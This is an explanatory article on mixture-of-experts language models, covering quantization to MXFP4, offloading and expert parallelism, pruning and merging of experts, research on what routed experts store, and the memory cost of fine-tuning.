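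Abnar and colleagues found the same relationship with a different design. When they fixed the total number of parameters, loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity instead of falling steadily as sparsity increased. The best sparsity rose with model size and fell with training budget. A developer who wants the best model for a small device, and can train it for a very long time, therefore has good reason to choose a dense one.

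The exact position of the boundary is less certain. The budgets of 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations are much larger than those Ludziejewski's team used to train its small models, and the team warns that its predictions are uncertain for models trained on very large amounts of text per weight. The team also used wide experts with one active per token, whereas most current models combine several narrow ones. Developers still release small MoE models, but these tend to be less sparse. The four models with the highest active share in Raschka's list, between 15% and 21%, all have fewer than 26 billion total parameters. One exception is ZAYA1-8B, which activates only 9% of its 8.4 billion parameters.

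Dense models can also have an advantage at the same loss. Abnar and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted their training text equally well. Sparsity made no difference on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect, but had not confirmed, that reading comprehension needs more computation per token than a model with few active parameters performs. When they let the models write out intermediate steps before answering, which adds computation without adding weights, the MoE models gained more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

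## What does it cost to store and run the experts?

A model's weights must be in memory before it can process a token, so the memory it needs depends on its total parameters. At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes. The 116.83 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b would then fill a checkpoint (the files that store the weights) of 233.7 billion bytes, or about 218 GiB. One GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, 7% more than a gigabyte (GB).

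The checkpoint that OpenAI released takes up only 60.8 GiB. The company used quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits each, at some loss of precision. It applied this to the expert weights, which take 4.25 bits each. If all other weights take 16 bits, the sum is:

- feed-forward blocks: 114.71 billion × 4.25 / 8 = 60.9 billion bytes, or 56.8 GiB
- everything else: 2.12 billion × 2 = 4.2 billion bytes, or 3.9 GiB

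The total of 60.7 GiB nearly matches the published size. For gpt-oss-20b, the same calculation gives the published figure of 12.8 GiB. Quantization lets the larger model run on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, while the 16-bit version would need at least three.

The largest models still need many processors. The 1.55 trillion routed weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 3.1 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4.25 bits they take 0.82 terabytes, which fills more than ten such processors.

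### The MXFP4 format

OpenAI's 4.25 bits per weight come from a format called MXFP4. It stores each weight as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for the size, which can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each block of 32 neighbouring weights also shares an 8-bit scale, which adds 8 / 32 = 0.25 bits per weight. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the scale by dividing the largest weight in the block by 6, though the format can only store scales that are powers of two. The conversion then divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest available number. Multiplying that number by the scale gives the approximate weight.

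One large weight can therefore reduce the precision of the other 31 in its block. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.05 in three invented blocks.

| Largest weight in the block | Scale | 0.05 divided by the scale | Rounded | Value after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1/32 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.72 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 1.44 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Small blocks limit this damage, at the price of storing more scales.

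### Why idle experts still need fast memory

AI processors have their own fast memory, from which they read the model's weights into their arithmetic units. A model generates text one token at a time for each user, and reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process tokens from many users in a batch, so that they can use each weight they read for several tokens.

An expert that one token does not use is usually used by another token in the same batch. In a layer with 256 routed experts and k = 8, if routing is even and independent across tokens, the probability that one token does not use a given expert is 1 − 8/256, or about 97%. The probability that none of the 64 tokens in a batch use it is (1 − 8/256)⁶⁴, or about 13%.

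| Tokens in the batch | Chance that an expert is unused | Experts in use, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 8 |
| 8 | 78% | 57 |
| 64 | 13% | 222 |
| 256 | 0.03% | 256 |

Real batches leave more experts unused, because the load is uneven and tokens from the same text tend to be alike. But the unused experts change with every step, and the server can't determine in advance which ones it will need, because each router works on the vector that the previous layers have just computed. (DeepSeek-V4's hash-routed layers are an exception, since the token alone determines their experts.) Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) also note in *Prune, Don't Merge* that generation slows down as the number of different experts read per step grows.

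Kumar, Yadav and Patel (2025), in *GPT-OSS-20B*, measured the memory, speed and energy use of gpt-oss-20b with all its experts in fast memory. They ran it at 16 bits on a single Nvidia H100 processor, one request at a time. The weights took up about 41.8 GB, or two bytes for each of the 20.9 billion parameters, although each token uses only 17% of them. With a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the model generated 31.3 tokens per second. Qwen3-32B, a dense model, generated 23.7 and needed 62.5 GB for its weights. The MoE model also used 26% less energy per generated token, but it took longer to produce its first token (460 milliseconds against 369), which the researchers attribute to routing.

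A speed advantage of about a third is small for a model with a ninth as many active parameters. Kumar and his co-authors used a general-purpose software library rather than the optimized programs that large services run, so the result shows how much of the theoretical saving can be lost in practice. They did not compare the quality of the models' answers.

### Moving experts in from slower memory

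Offloading keeps some of the experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and larger than the processor's fast memory, and copies them to the fast memory when a router selects them. This saves fast memory but adds waiting time.

For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses four experts in each of its 36 layers, or 144 in all. Each expert takes up 13.2 million bytes in MXFP4, so the 144 take up 1.9 GB. Copying them into fast memory over a connection that carries 50 GB per second, an assumed but realistic speed, takes 38 milliseconds. Even if everything else took no time, the model could generate at most 26 tokens per second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 12.8 GB of routed experts per token, so its limit would be about four tokens per second. A system can exceed these calculated limits if it keeps frequently used experts in fast memory, while other delays would make it slower.

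A dense model as large as gpt-oss-120b would have to copy all of its weights for every token, over 30 times as much as gpt-oss-120b copies. Offloading therefore suits MoE models better than dense ones when there is only one user. With 64 users, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 111 of the 128 experts in each layer of gpt-oss-120b. Copying them would take about a second per step, so each user would get roughly one token per second.

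### Spreading experts over many processors

Large services keep all experts in fast memory by spreading them across many processors, which is called expert parallelism. *DeepSeek-V4* divides a layer's work into four stages. In the first, the system sends each token's vector to the processors that hold its chosen experts. The experts do their matrix multiplications in the second and third stages. In the fourth, the system sends the results back and adds them up.

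If these stages run one after another, the arithmetic units wait while the vectors travel. DeepSeek's engineers found that the travel takes less time than the arithmetic, so the two can overlap. Their program splits the experts into small groups called waves. While one wave computes, the next wave's vectors arrive and the previous wave's results leave. On Nvidia and Huawei processors, the program ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong programs that keep communication and arithmetic separate, and up to 1.96 times as fast where batches are small and quick responses matter.

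The necessary connection speed depends on the width of the experts. For one token and one expert, the three matrices require 6 × d × f operations, where d is the hidden size and f is the expert width. The token's vector takes d bytes on the way out, at 8 bits per number, and 2 × d bytes on the way back, at 16 bits. That gives 6df / 3d = 2f operations per byte, or 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose experts are 3,072 wide. A processor that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second then needs a connection of about 163 GB per second, and anything faster brings little benefit. Experts half as wide would need twice that speed, which is one reason models with many narrow experts are harder to run efficiently.

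### Why the experts get low precision first

Compressing the routed experts saves the most memory. Storing the experts of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits per weight instead of 16 saves 157 GiB. Storing all the other weights at 4.25 bits too would save less than 3 GiB more. It would also be riskier, because every token passes through those weights, while a rounding error in a routed expert affects only the tokens sent to it.

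Routers are particularly sensitive to error. If two experts have nearly the same score, a tiny error can change which one runs, making the output jump instead of shifting slightly. Wang and his co-authors at the chipmaker AMD therefore leave the routers and the output embedding at higher precision, although they convert attention to lower precision.

Smaller weights also take less time to read from memory, but they don't speed up the arithmetic yet. DeepSeek multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit vectors, which current processors do no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The company estimates that future hardware could make this multiplication a third more efficient.

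### Training with 4-bit experts

Developers can round the weights after training, but the model then cannot adapt to the errors. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training. OpenAI used it in the later stages of training gpt-oss, and DeepSeek did the same for the experts of DeepSeek-V4.

DeepSeek's system keeps a 32-bit master copy of every expert weight. In each training step, it rounds the master copy to 4 bits, converts the result to 8 bits, and computes with that. The second conversion loses nothing, because the 8-bit format covers a wider range of magnitudes, so the scales of the small blocks can be multiplied into the 8-bit values. This works only if the scales within a larger block do not differ too much, and DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition. The system then applies the gradient to the master copy as if there had been no rounding.

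The master copy is necessary because a single training step changes a weight very little. If the model stored only the 4-bit value, most changes would be too small to reach the next available number, and rounding would cancel them. Rounding can also cancel a small correction to a finished 4-bit model. During reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scored answers, DeepSeek generates text with the actual 4-bit weights so that the model behaves exactly as it will after release.

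The AMD team also trained gpt-oss-20b from scratch with MXFP4 arithmetic. After 16,128 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.3350, against 3.3283 for a 16-bit run, so perplexity was less than 1% higher.

The team's basic 4-bit recipe ended at 3.3418, so the improved one closed about half of the gap to 16-bit training. It did this by suppressing oscillation. When a master weight lies near the boundary between two 4-bit values, tiny changes can flip the rounded weight back and forth, so the model keeps changing although the master weight hardly moves. Every 200 steps, the program compares how far each rounded weight and its master weight have moved. If the rounded weight has moved more than four times as far, the program sets the master weight to the current rounded value, away from the boundary.

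| Training run | Loss after 16,128 steps | Steps to reach a loss of 3.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.3283 | 15,360 |
| MXFP4, basic recipe | 3.3418 | 18,432 |
| MXFP4, with oscillation suppressed | 3.3350 | 16,128 |

The best recipe needed 5% more steps than 16-bit training to reach the target loss. But Wang and colleagues at AMD measured the loss only every 768 steps, which is the difference between the two runs, so the true delay could be smaller or larger. The runs were also short. With 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, the model saw about 2.1 billion tokens, while large models train on trillions. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on processors that lack it, so they could test its accuracy but not its speed.

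### Removing and merging experts

Quantization keeps every expert, while pruning deletes some of them along with their router vectors. The router then chooses its k experts from those that remain. Merging replaces a group of experts with a single expert whose weights are an average of the group's. Pruning and merging shrink the model without changing the number of experts used per token, so the arithmetic per token stays the same.

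Studies often test these methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 30.5 billion weights and 128 routed experts per layer. At 16 bits per weight, the experts take up about 58 of its 61 GB. Deleting a quarter of them saves about 14.5 GB, and deleting half saves 29 GB. Quantizing all of them to 4.25 bits per weight would save 43 GB, so developers usually quantize first. They can combine this with pruning or merging, though Rasymas and Kvedaras caution that the effects do not simply add up.

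#### How the methods choose experts

Some early methods searched for the best set of experts to keep, as *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) explains. They tried different subsets and compared the layer's output with the original on sample text, known as calibration text. There are only 70 ways to keep four of eight experts, but about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of 128. Later methods instead score each expert after a single pass over the calibration text and delete the lowest-scoring ones.

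The simplest score is how often the router picks an expert. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, use a different one:

score of expert j = average of gⱼ × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens routed to expert j

Here gⱼ is the router's weight for the expert and ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ is the length of its output vector. The average covers only the tokens that the expert processes, so specialists aren't penalized for running rarely. If one expert runs on 1,000 tokens with an average contribution of 0.2 and another runs on only 10 with an average of 2.0, pruning by usage count would delete the second expert, while REAP would delete the first.

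Merging methods first decide which experts to group. M-SMoE starts each group with one of the most frequently used experts, then assigns the other experts to groups by how similar their router scores are. According to *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026), HC-SMoE groups experts with similar average outputs. Both methods then average the weights within each group, giving more influence to frequently used experts.

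*Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) argues for merging experts because deleting them can permanently destroy useful knowledge, while averaging them keeps some of it. It also describes a weakness of merging. The inner positions of an expert have no fixed order, so position 5 in one expert may do the job of position 300 in another, and averaging position by position would mix unrelated weights. M-SMoE reorders the positions before averaging, but most merging methods don't.

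#### Why averaging can go wrong

Lasby and colleagues, from the chipmaker Cerebras and the University of Calgary, identify another source of error. In M-SMoE and HC-SMoE, a merged expert receives the sum of the router weights that its members would have had, so the router can no longer vary the balance between those members.

Suppose the router sends two tokens to both expert 1 and expert 2, with weights of 0.4 and 0.1 for the first token and 0.1 and 0.4 for the second. The merged expert gets a weight of 0.5 for each token, which is equivalent to 0.25 for each original expert. Each output is then off by 0.15 times the difference between the two experts' outputs, and no fixed average can be right for both tokens. Lasby's team shows that the error grows as the router's balance between the experts varies more and as the experts differ more.

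Pruning causes an error only for tokens that would have used the deleted expert. The next-best expert takes its place, and the router keeps full control over the remaining experts. But the replacement may be poor, and the researchers acknowledge that neither pruning nor merging is better in every case. Their calculation also assumes that averaging two experts' weights is equivalent to averaging their outputs, which is only approximately true.

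#### What the compressed models lose

Lasby's team tested models with 21 billion to 1 trillion parameters and did not train them after compressing them. The table shows average scores, in percent, for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Version | Coding | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| 25% removed, REAP pruning | 55.1 | 80.4 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
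| 25% removed, M-SMoE merging | 53.7 | 80.5 | 88.6 | 55.8 |
| 25% removed, HC-SMoE merging | 50.5 | 49.7 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| 50% removed, REAP pruning | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| 50% removed, M-SMoE merging | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| 50% removed, HC-SMoE merging | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |

HC-SMoE did best on multiple-choice questions, which explains why earlier studies favoured merging. These tests only check which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability. When the model writes its own answer, each token builds on the previous ones, and the merged models drifted further from the original as the text got longer. M-SMoE did slightly better on creative writing with half the experts removed. It also did better at coding in models with few, wide experts, whose routers vary the balance between experts less.

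Deleting half the experts in Kimi K2, a very large model whose expert weights were already quantized to 4 bits, lowered its coding score only from 63.1% to 62.4%. But its multiple-choice average fell from 78.0% to 64.3%, and its score on tool use over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. Lasby's team uses the term "near-lossless", which fits the coding result but not the model as a whole.

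Calibrating on general web text instead of programming examples made coding scores collapse, in several cases to zero. Pruning also has a practical advantage for quantized models, because deleting an expert leaves the others unchanged, while an average of 4-bit experts has to be quantized again.

#### Two comparisons that disagree

REAM, a newer merging method that Jha and colleagues published in 2026, avoids the problem of summed router weights. It ranks experts by their REAP scores, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and merges the others into them. The router keeps only the remaining experts' own vectors. With a quarter of the experts removed from a later version of the same Qwen3 model, REAM scored 69.8 on tasks that require written answers, compared with 68.6 for REAP.

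Rasymas and Kvedaras give reasons to doubt this lead. Each score is the best from ten mixtures of calibration text. Averaged over all ten, the two methods are practically equal on these benchmarks, with REAM at 63.8 and REAP at 64.0, although REAM was ahead in six. Jha's team also calibrated REAM layer by layer, so that each layer could adapt to the changes in earlier ones, but calibrated REAP in a single pass. The team estimates that this difference is worth about one point.

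The gap was much larger on real work. Rasymas and Kvedaras, who work at the web-hosting company Hostinger, compared the methods on five tasks from the company's products, with 2,000 examples each in up to 35 languages. They removed 25% or 50% of the experts from two models with about 30 billion parameters, which made 20 comparisons. REAP was significantly better in 16 and REAM in two, both of which involved copying a brand name from a description.

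The next table gives the Qwen3 model's results on the two free-text tasks. In the first, the model writes short descriptions of web domains, which count as correct if an AI judge accepts them. In the second, it writes marketing emails as complete HTML pages, which are scored out of 100.

| Version | Domain descriptions accepted | Email score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% | 70.2 |
| 25% removed, REAP | 80.5% | 71.1 |
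| 25% removed, REAM | 62.4% | 40.9 |
| 50% removed, REAP | 71.3% | 45.3 |
| 50% removed, REAM | 63.4% | 25.1 |

Most of the lost points came from violations of the required format. An email scores zero if it breaks a basic rule, such as having a layout that does not fit a phone screen. Emails that passed these checks scored nearly as well as before, averaging 75.0 for REAM at 25%, against 79.2 for the original. In the domain descriptions, compressed models often copied the English words "This domain" from their instructions and then continued in another language. REAM at 25% did this in 39.6% of the non-English cases, compared with 3.3% for the original.

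Compression can also increase the computation needed to run a model. Some compressed models fell into loops and repeated text until they reached the length limit. With half of its experts merged, Qwen3 generated 11.4 million tokens for the 2,000 emails, twice the original model's 5.7 million.

These results favour pruning for tasks of this kind, but they come from one compression run per setting, with mostly English calibration text. The Hostinger researchers also had to adapt REAM's program to their second model and did not tune it. Neither their tasks nor those of Lasby's team tested whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

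*RAZOR* (2026) notes that developers can combine pruning or merging with other choices, such as removing more experts from some layers than from others. One method, Router KD, retrains only the routers so that the compressed model's predictions match those of the original. Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that this kind of retraining might narrow the gap between merging and pruning, but they have not tested it.

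## What do routed experts hold that the shared parts do not?

After Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts in Kimi K2, the remaining weights could make up for the loss in coding but not on multiple-choice questions. Experiments on single experts and small groups show that routed experts hold many narrow patterns, including much of what a model needs to recall particular facts. But recalling one fact usually takes several experts in different layers, along with attention and the other shared parts. The model can often still answer after researchers switch off the experts that seemed to matter most.

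### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

The usual account of how a feed-forward block stores knowledge comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021). It treats the block as a memory with one entry for each inner position. Each entry has a key, which determines how strongly the entry responds to the incoming vector, and a value, which is a vector of length d. The block multiplies each value by its entry's response and adds up the results.

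Geva's team found that keys respond to recognizable patterns in the training text, and that each value makes certain next tokens more likely. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers and more related to meaning in the upper ones. For instance, an entry might respond to text about Canada's capital and raise the score of "Ottawa". Many entries respond to any given token, so the output is usually a blend of their values.

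*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) applies this account to MoE layers. It calls an expert's whole inner vector, which the gate and up matrices produce, the "key", and the output that the down matrix computes from that vector the "value". Each expert has its own three matrices, so two experts that receive the same token produce different keys and values. The layer is therefore a collection of separate memories, and the router determines which of them each token uses. A layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 routed experts with 2,880 entries each, or 368,640 in total, and each token uses 11,520 of them. A shared expert has the same kind of entries, but every token uses all of them.

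In principle, a router could divide knowledge neatly among these memories. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified language in which each task consists of sentence templates, such as "… is in …", and a table of pairs, such as Paris and France. The proof constructs a transformer with one layer and one active expert per token. Attention separates the template's wording from the subject, the router picks the expert that belongs to the template, and the expert looks up the subject in its table. If a task has T templates of up to L words each and a table of fewer than N pairs, its expert needs at most L × T + N inner positions. For example, three templates of up to ten words and a table of fewer than 200 pairs would need at most 230 positions.

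The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them. In the team's experiments on synthetic data, experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training objective explicitly rewarded that match than under standard objectives.

### How researchers measure specialization

Researchers use four main methods to find out what the experts in a trained model do.

| Method | Procedure | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
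|---|---|---|---|
| Routing counts | Count the topics, languages or tokens that reach each expert | The router treats these inputs differently | Whether the expert's output affects the answer |
| Probing | Train a small classifier on the model's internal numbers | The numbers contain certain information | Whether the model uses that information |
| Ablation | Switch off an expert and run the model again | The model needed the expert for this answer | What the expert contributed |
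| Causal tracing | Damage the input, then restore one internal state at a time | The restored state brings back some of the answer | Where the model stores the fact |

When removing an expert has no measurable effect, the result is hard to interpret because another expert may have compensated. The result also depends on how the expert is removed. Letting the router pick the next-best expert tests whether the model can manage without the original, while leaving its slot empty isolates what the original was adding.

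Routing counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but a pattern in the routing need not affect what the model does. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) showed this with 290 pairs of worked solutions, one correct and one with an error in the step being examined. In eight of nine MoE models, a classifier could predict from the router scores whether the step was correct, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

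The researchers then asked each model to judge a step while they replaced its router scores with scores recorded from another solution. Replacing the scores in all layers shifted the judgment in all nine models, but whether the recorded scores came from a correct or an incorrect step mattered in only one. When they instead replaced the running vector after a single layer, the correctness of the source step mattered in eight. The routing reflected whether steps were correct, but most of the models showed no sign of using that information in their judgments.

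### Subjects or narrow operations

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialize in broad subjects, such as biology or programming, or in particular tokens and points of grammar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) attributes the subject view to the papers on DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE (an open research model), and the token view to those on Mixtral and OpenMoE. Much of the evidence on both sides consists of routing counts, but these don't easily distinguish the two views because subjects differ in vocabulary. For example, program code contains many brackets, so an expert that handles brackets will look like a programming expert.

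Herbst and colleagues propose a position in between. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, describe every expert in selected layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they collected the 20 texts in which its weighted output, gⱼ × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖, peaked highest. (REAP, the pruning method, ranks experts by the average of the same quantity.) Gemini wrote a one-sentence description from these texts and from the tokens that the expert made more likely. It then used the description to tell ten texts on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were. For most experts, the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed or false matches, was above 0.8.

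| Expert | Role according to its description |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Endings of chemical and biological terms, such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and legal citations |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Continuations after words such as "and" and "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

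The patent expert fits the subject view, and the word-ending expert fits the token view. The LaTeX expert does one small job, and only in one kind of text. Herbst's team considers this combination typical and calls such experts "fine-grained task experts".

As a check that does not depend on descriptions, the team grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and compared the clusters each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In the late layers of OLMoE, experts differed from the average far more with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence that experts have narrow roles. But part of this gap would appear whatever the experts do, because merging clusters tends to hide differences between experts and cannot create them.

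Probing gave further evidence that experts have narrow roles. The researchers tried to recognize 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of program code, from a single inner position in each of 12 models. This often worked almost perfectly in MoE models, while dense models with a similar number of active parameters usually needed several positions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer, did better than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. The method somewhat favors MoE models, because the researchers could choose the best expert from the whole model and tested it only on tokens that the router sent to it.

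It is less clear whether the model needs these experts for the jobs in their descriptions. For 30 OLMoE experts, the team generated test sentences such as "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should help predict "room". It then calculated how much each expert's output raised the score of the expected word. In most cases, the expert under test was the largest contributor or at least among the top eight. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight requires little more than being selected. Herbst and his co-authors call this test causal, although they did not switch off or change any expert.

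### How many experts a fact depends on

Ablation shows that routed and shared experts depend on each other. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen1.5-MoE complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is the city of" with only some of the experts in each layer running.

| Experts running in each layer | Correct answer among the model's top ten |
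|---|---|
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Two highest-scoring routed experts only | 0% |
| Shared expert and the highest-scoring routed expert | 82% |
| Shared expert and four routed experts (normal operation) | 85% |

Li and colleagues infer that the shared expert does general groundwork, such as recognizing Canada as a country, while routed experts supply the specific answer. The figures are compatible with this but do not establish it, because removing the shared expert from every layer changes the input to all later layers, which could make the model fail at any task.

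Recall also depends on attention. Suppressing a single attention head lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking) by 29% and cut the router's weight on the top four experts by about half. Forcing the model to use one important expert brought the score back to 85% of its original value.

For each type of fact, Li's team then identified the routed experts that contributed most and blocked up to ten of them.

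| Model and type of fact | Normal | Top 1 blocked | Top 5 blocked | Top 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, capital cities | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, languages of countries | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| OLMoE, capital cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| OLMoE, languages of countries | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

No single expert was indispensable for these facts. (The paper's abstract gives a 76% drop for OLMoE, but the detailed results for capital cities show a fall to 0.76.) Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's greater robustness to its shared experts and larger number of layers. The two models differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

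#### Tracing a fact to one expert

Ablation measures what the model loses without an expert, while causal tracing measures how much of an answer one component can restore. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for dense models in 2022. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to experts in four steps.

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the score of the correct next token, "Virginia", was ahead of a wrong one, "Milan".
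2. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which reduced this lead.
3. They ran the noisy prompt again but replaced one MoE layer's output at the last token with the output from the clean run. The resulting increase in the lead is called the rescue.
4. They repeated this with the contribution of one expert instead of the whole layer.

The team used 128 facts to select a layer and an expert in each model, and another 128 to test the selection.

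| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer and expert | layer 44, expert 69 | layer 19, expert 6 |
| Rescue by the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Rescue by the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Selected expert compared with other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, the whole layer's rescue of 0.901 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 2.5. One of the eight active experts had a rescue of 0.463, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and accounts for 51% of the layer's effect. This contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact brought no improvement. Even so, the correct answer never became the model's first choice. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but the router's chosen pair did better than random pairs.

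Expert 69 is unlikely to be the place where Qwen3 stores any one of these facts. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active on at least half of the facts in the selection set, which covered many different subjects. Such an expert may hold a large number of facts, or it may carry out a step that the model uses to recall many different facts. The researchers say their method does not identify where knowledge is stored.

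#### Switching off the experts for one question

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts that matter for one particular question, excluding widely used ones. They used the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in Romanian, say, but incorrectly in Bengali. For each question, they compared the routing in languages where the model answered correctly with the routing in languages where it didn't, and selected up to 25 experts that were more active when the answer was correct. They then switched off these experts all at once, let the router choose replacements, and asked the question again in every language.

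| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 381 | 325 |
| Experts switched off per question, on average | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions lost in every language | 69 | 38 |

Switching off about 0.3% of the experts therefore removed a large share of the correct answers, mostly for the intended question. Because the control paired questions at random, it does not show whether these experts are specific to a single fact or needed for everything about one narrow subject.

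These results are also the best evidence that models store knowledge redundantly. Over half of the correct answers stayed correct when experts were switched off, and most of the experts identified for a question were unique to it and lay in many different layers. Switching off experts also corrected 3% to 4% of the wrong answers, compared with random variation of about 2% between runs. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the model can sometimes reach a fact by another route, so the experts they switched off may have mattered even where the answer stayed correct. But some answers could also have stayed correct because the method missed important experts.

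Well-known facts are probably stored more redundantly than these figures suggest. The method works only for questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and not in others, so it selects fragile knowledge. When a model answered a question correctly in more than 80% of the languages, switching off the experts had much less effect.

The evidence for redundancy is compatible with narrow roles, because an expert can do one very specific job that other experts, or the shared parts, could do in its absence. The evidence is harder to reconcile with the arrangement in Nandakumar's proof, where each task has a single expert and no substitute.

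### Why locating a fact does not show where to edit it

In dense models, locating a fact with causal tracing is almost no help in predicting the best layer at which to edit it. Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun found this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at different layers and comparing the success of the edits with the tracing results. Some of the best-known methods of knowledge editing began with the assumption this finding contradicts, that the way to correct a fact is to find the weights responsible for it and change those.

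One reason is that tracing measures which component restores the old answer, while an edit succeeds if a changed component can produce a new one. Suppose three experts add 3, 1 and 1 points to the score of "Ottawa" and nothing to "Toronto". Tracing would single out the first expert. Yet editing any one of the three to add 6 points to "Toronto" would change the answer, because the layers add their outputs to the same running vector.

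In an MoE model, the edited expert must also run for the edit to take effect. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the experts involved in recall vary with the wording and language of a question, so an edit to one expert might work for the original prompt but not for a paraphrase. A widely used expert such as Qwen3's expert 69 would run more often, but changing it could disturb many other facts.

None of the MoE studies described here tests whether the result from Hase's team also applies to experts. Li, Lu and Bandarkar and their co-authors switched experts off, forced them on or restored their outputs, but did not edit the experts they had found. A direct test would edit each expert separately and compare the success of each edit with that expert's tracing score. The editing method that Maksimov and colleagues propose calculates changes for all experts in a layer together, so it requires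 choosing layers but not individual experts.

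## Why is it costly to retrain routed experts?

Retraining a finished model on new data, called fine-tuning, does not require choosing which weights to edit, because the gradient of the loss determines how each weight changes. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 takes about as much arithmetic as fine-tuning a dense model with 37 billion weights, but 18 times as much memory, because each of its 671 billion stored weights needs its own working data. Each expert also learns from only a small part of the text. Small changes can be lost when the experts' weights are rounded back to 4 bits, and shifts in routing can make training collapse.

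### Optimizer memory

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes for each trained weight:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight that the model computes with
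- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy, which accumulates the small changes
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 32 bits each

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. By this measure, the 653.9 billion routed weights of DeepSeek-V3 need 10.5 TB of memory, or 131 processors with 80 GB each. The other weights need 0.27 TB, or four processors. A developer who trains only these other weights must still store the frozen experts, but they take up 1.3 TB at 2 bytes per weight.

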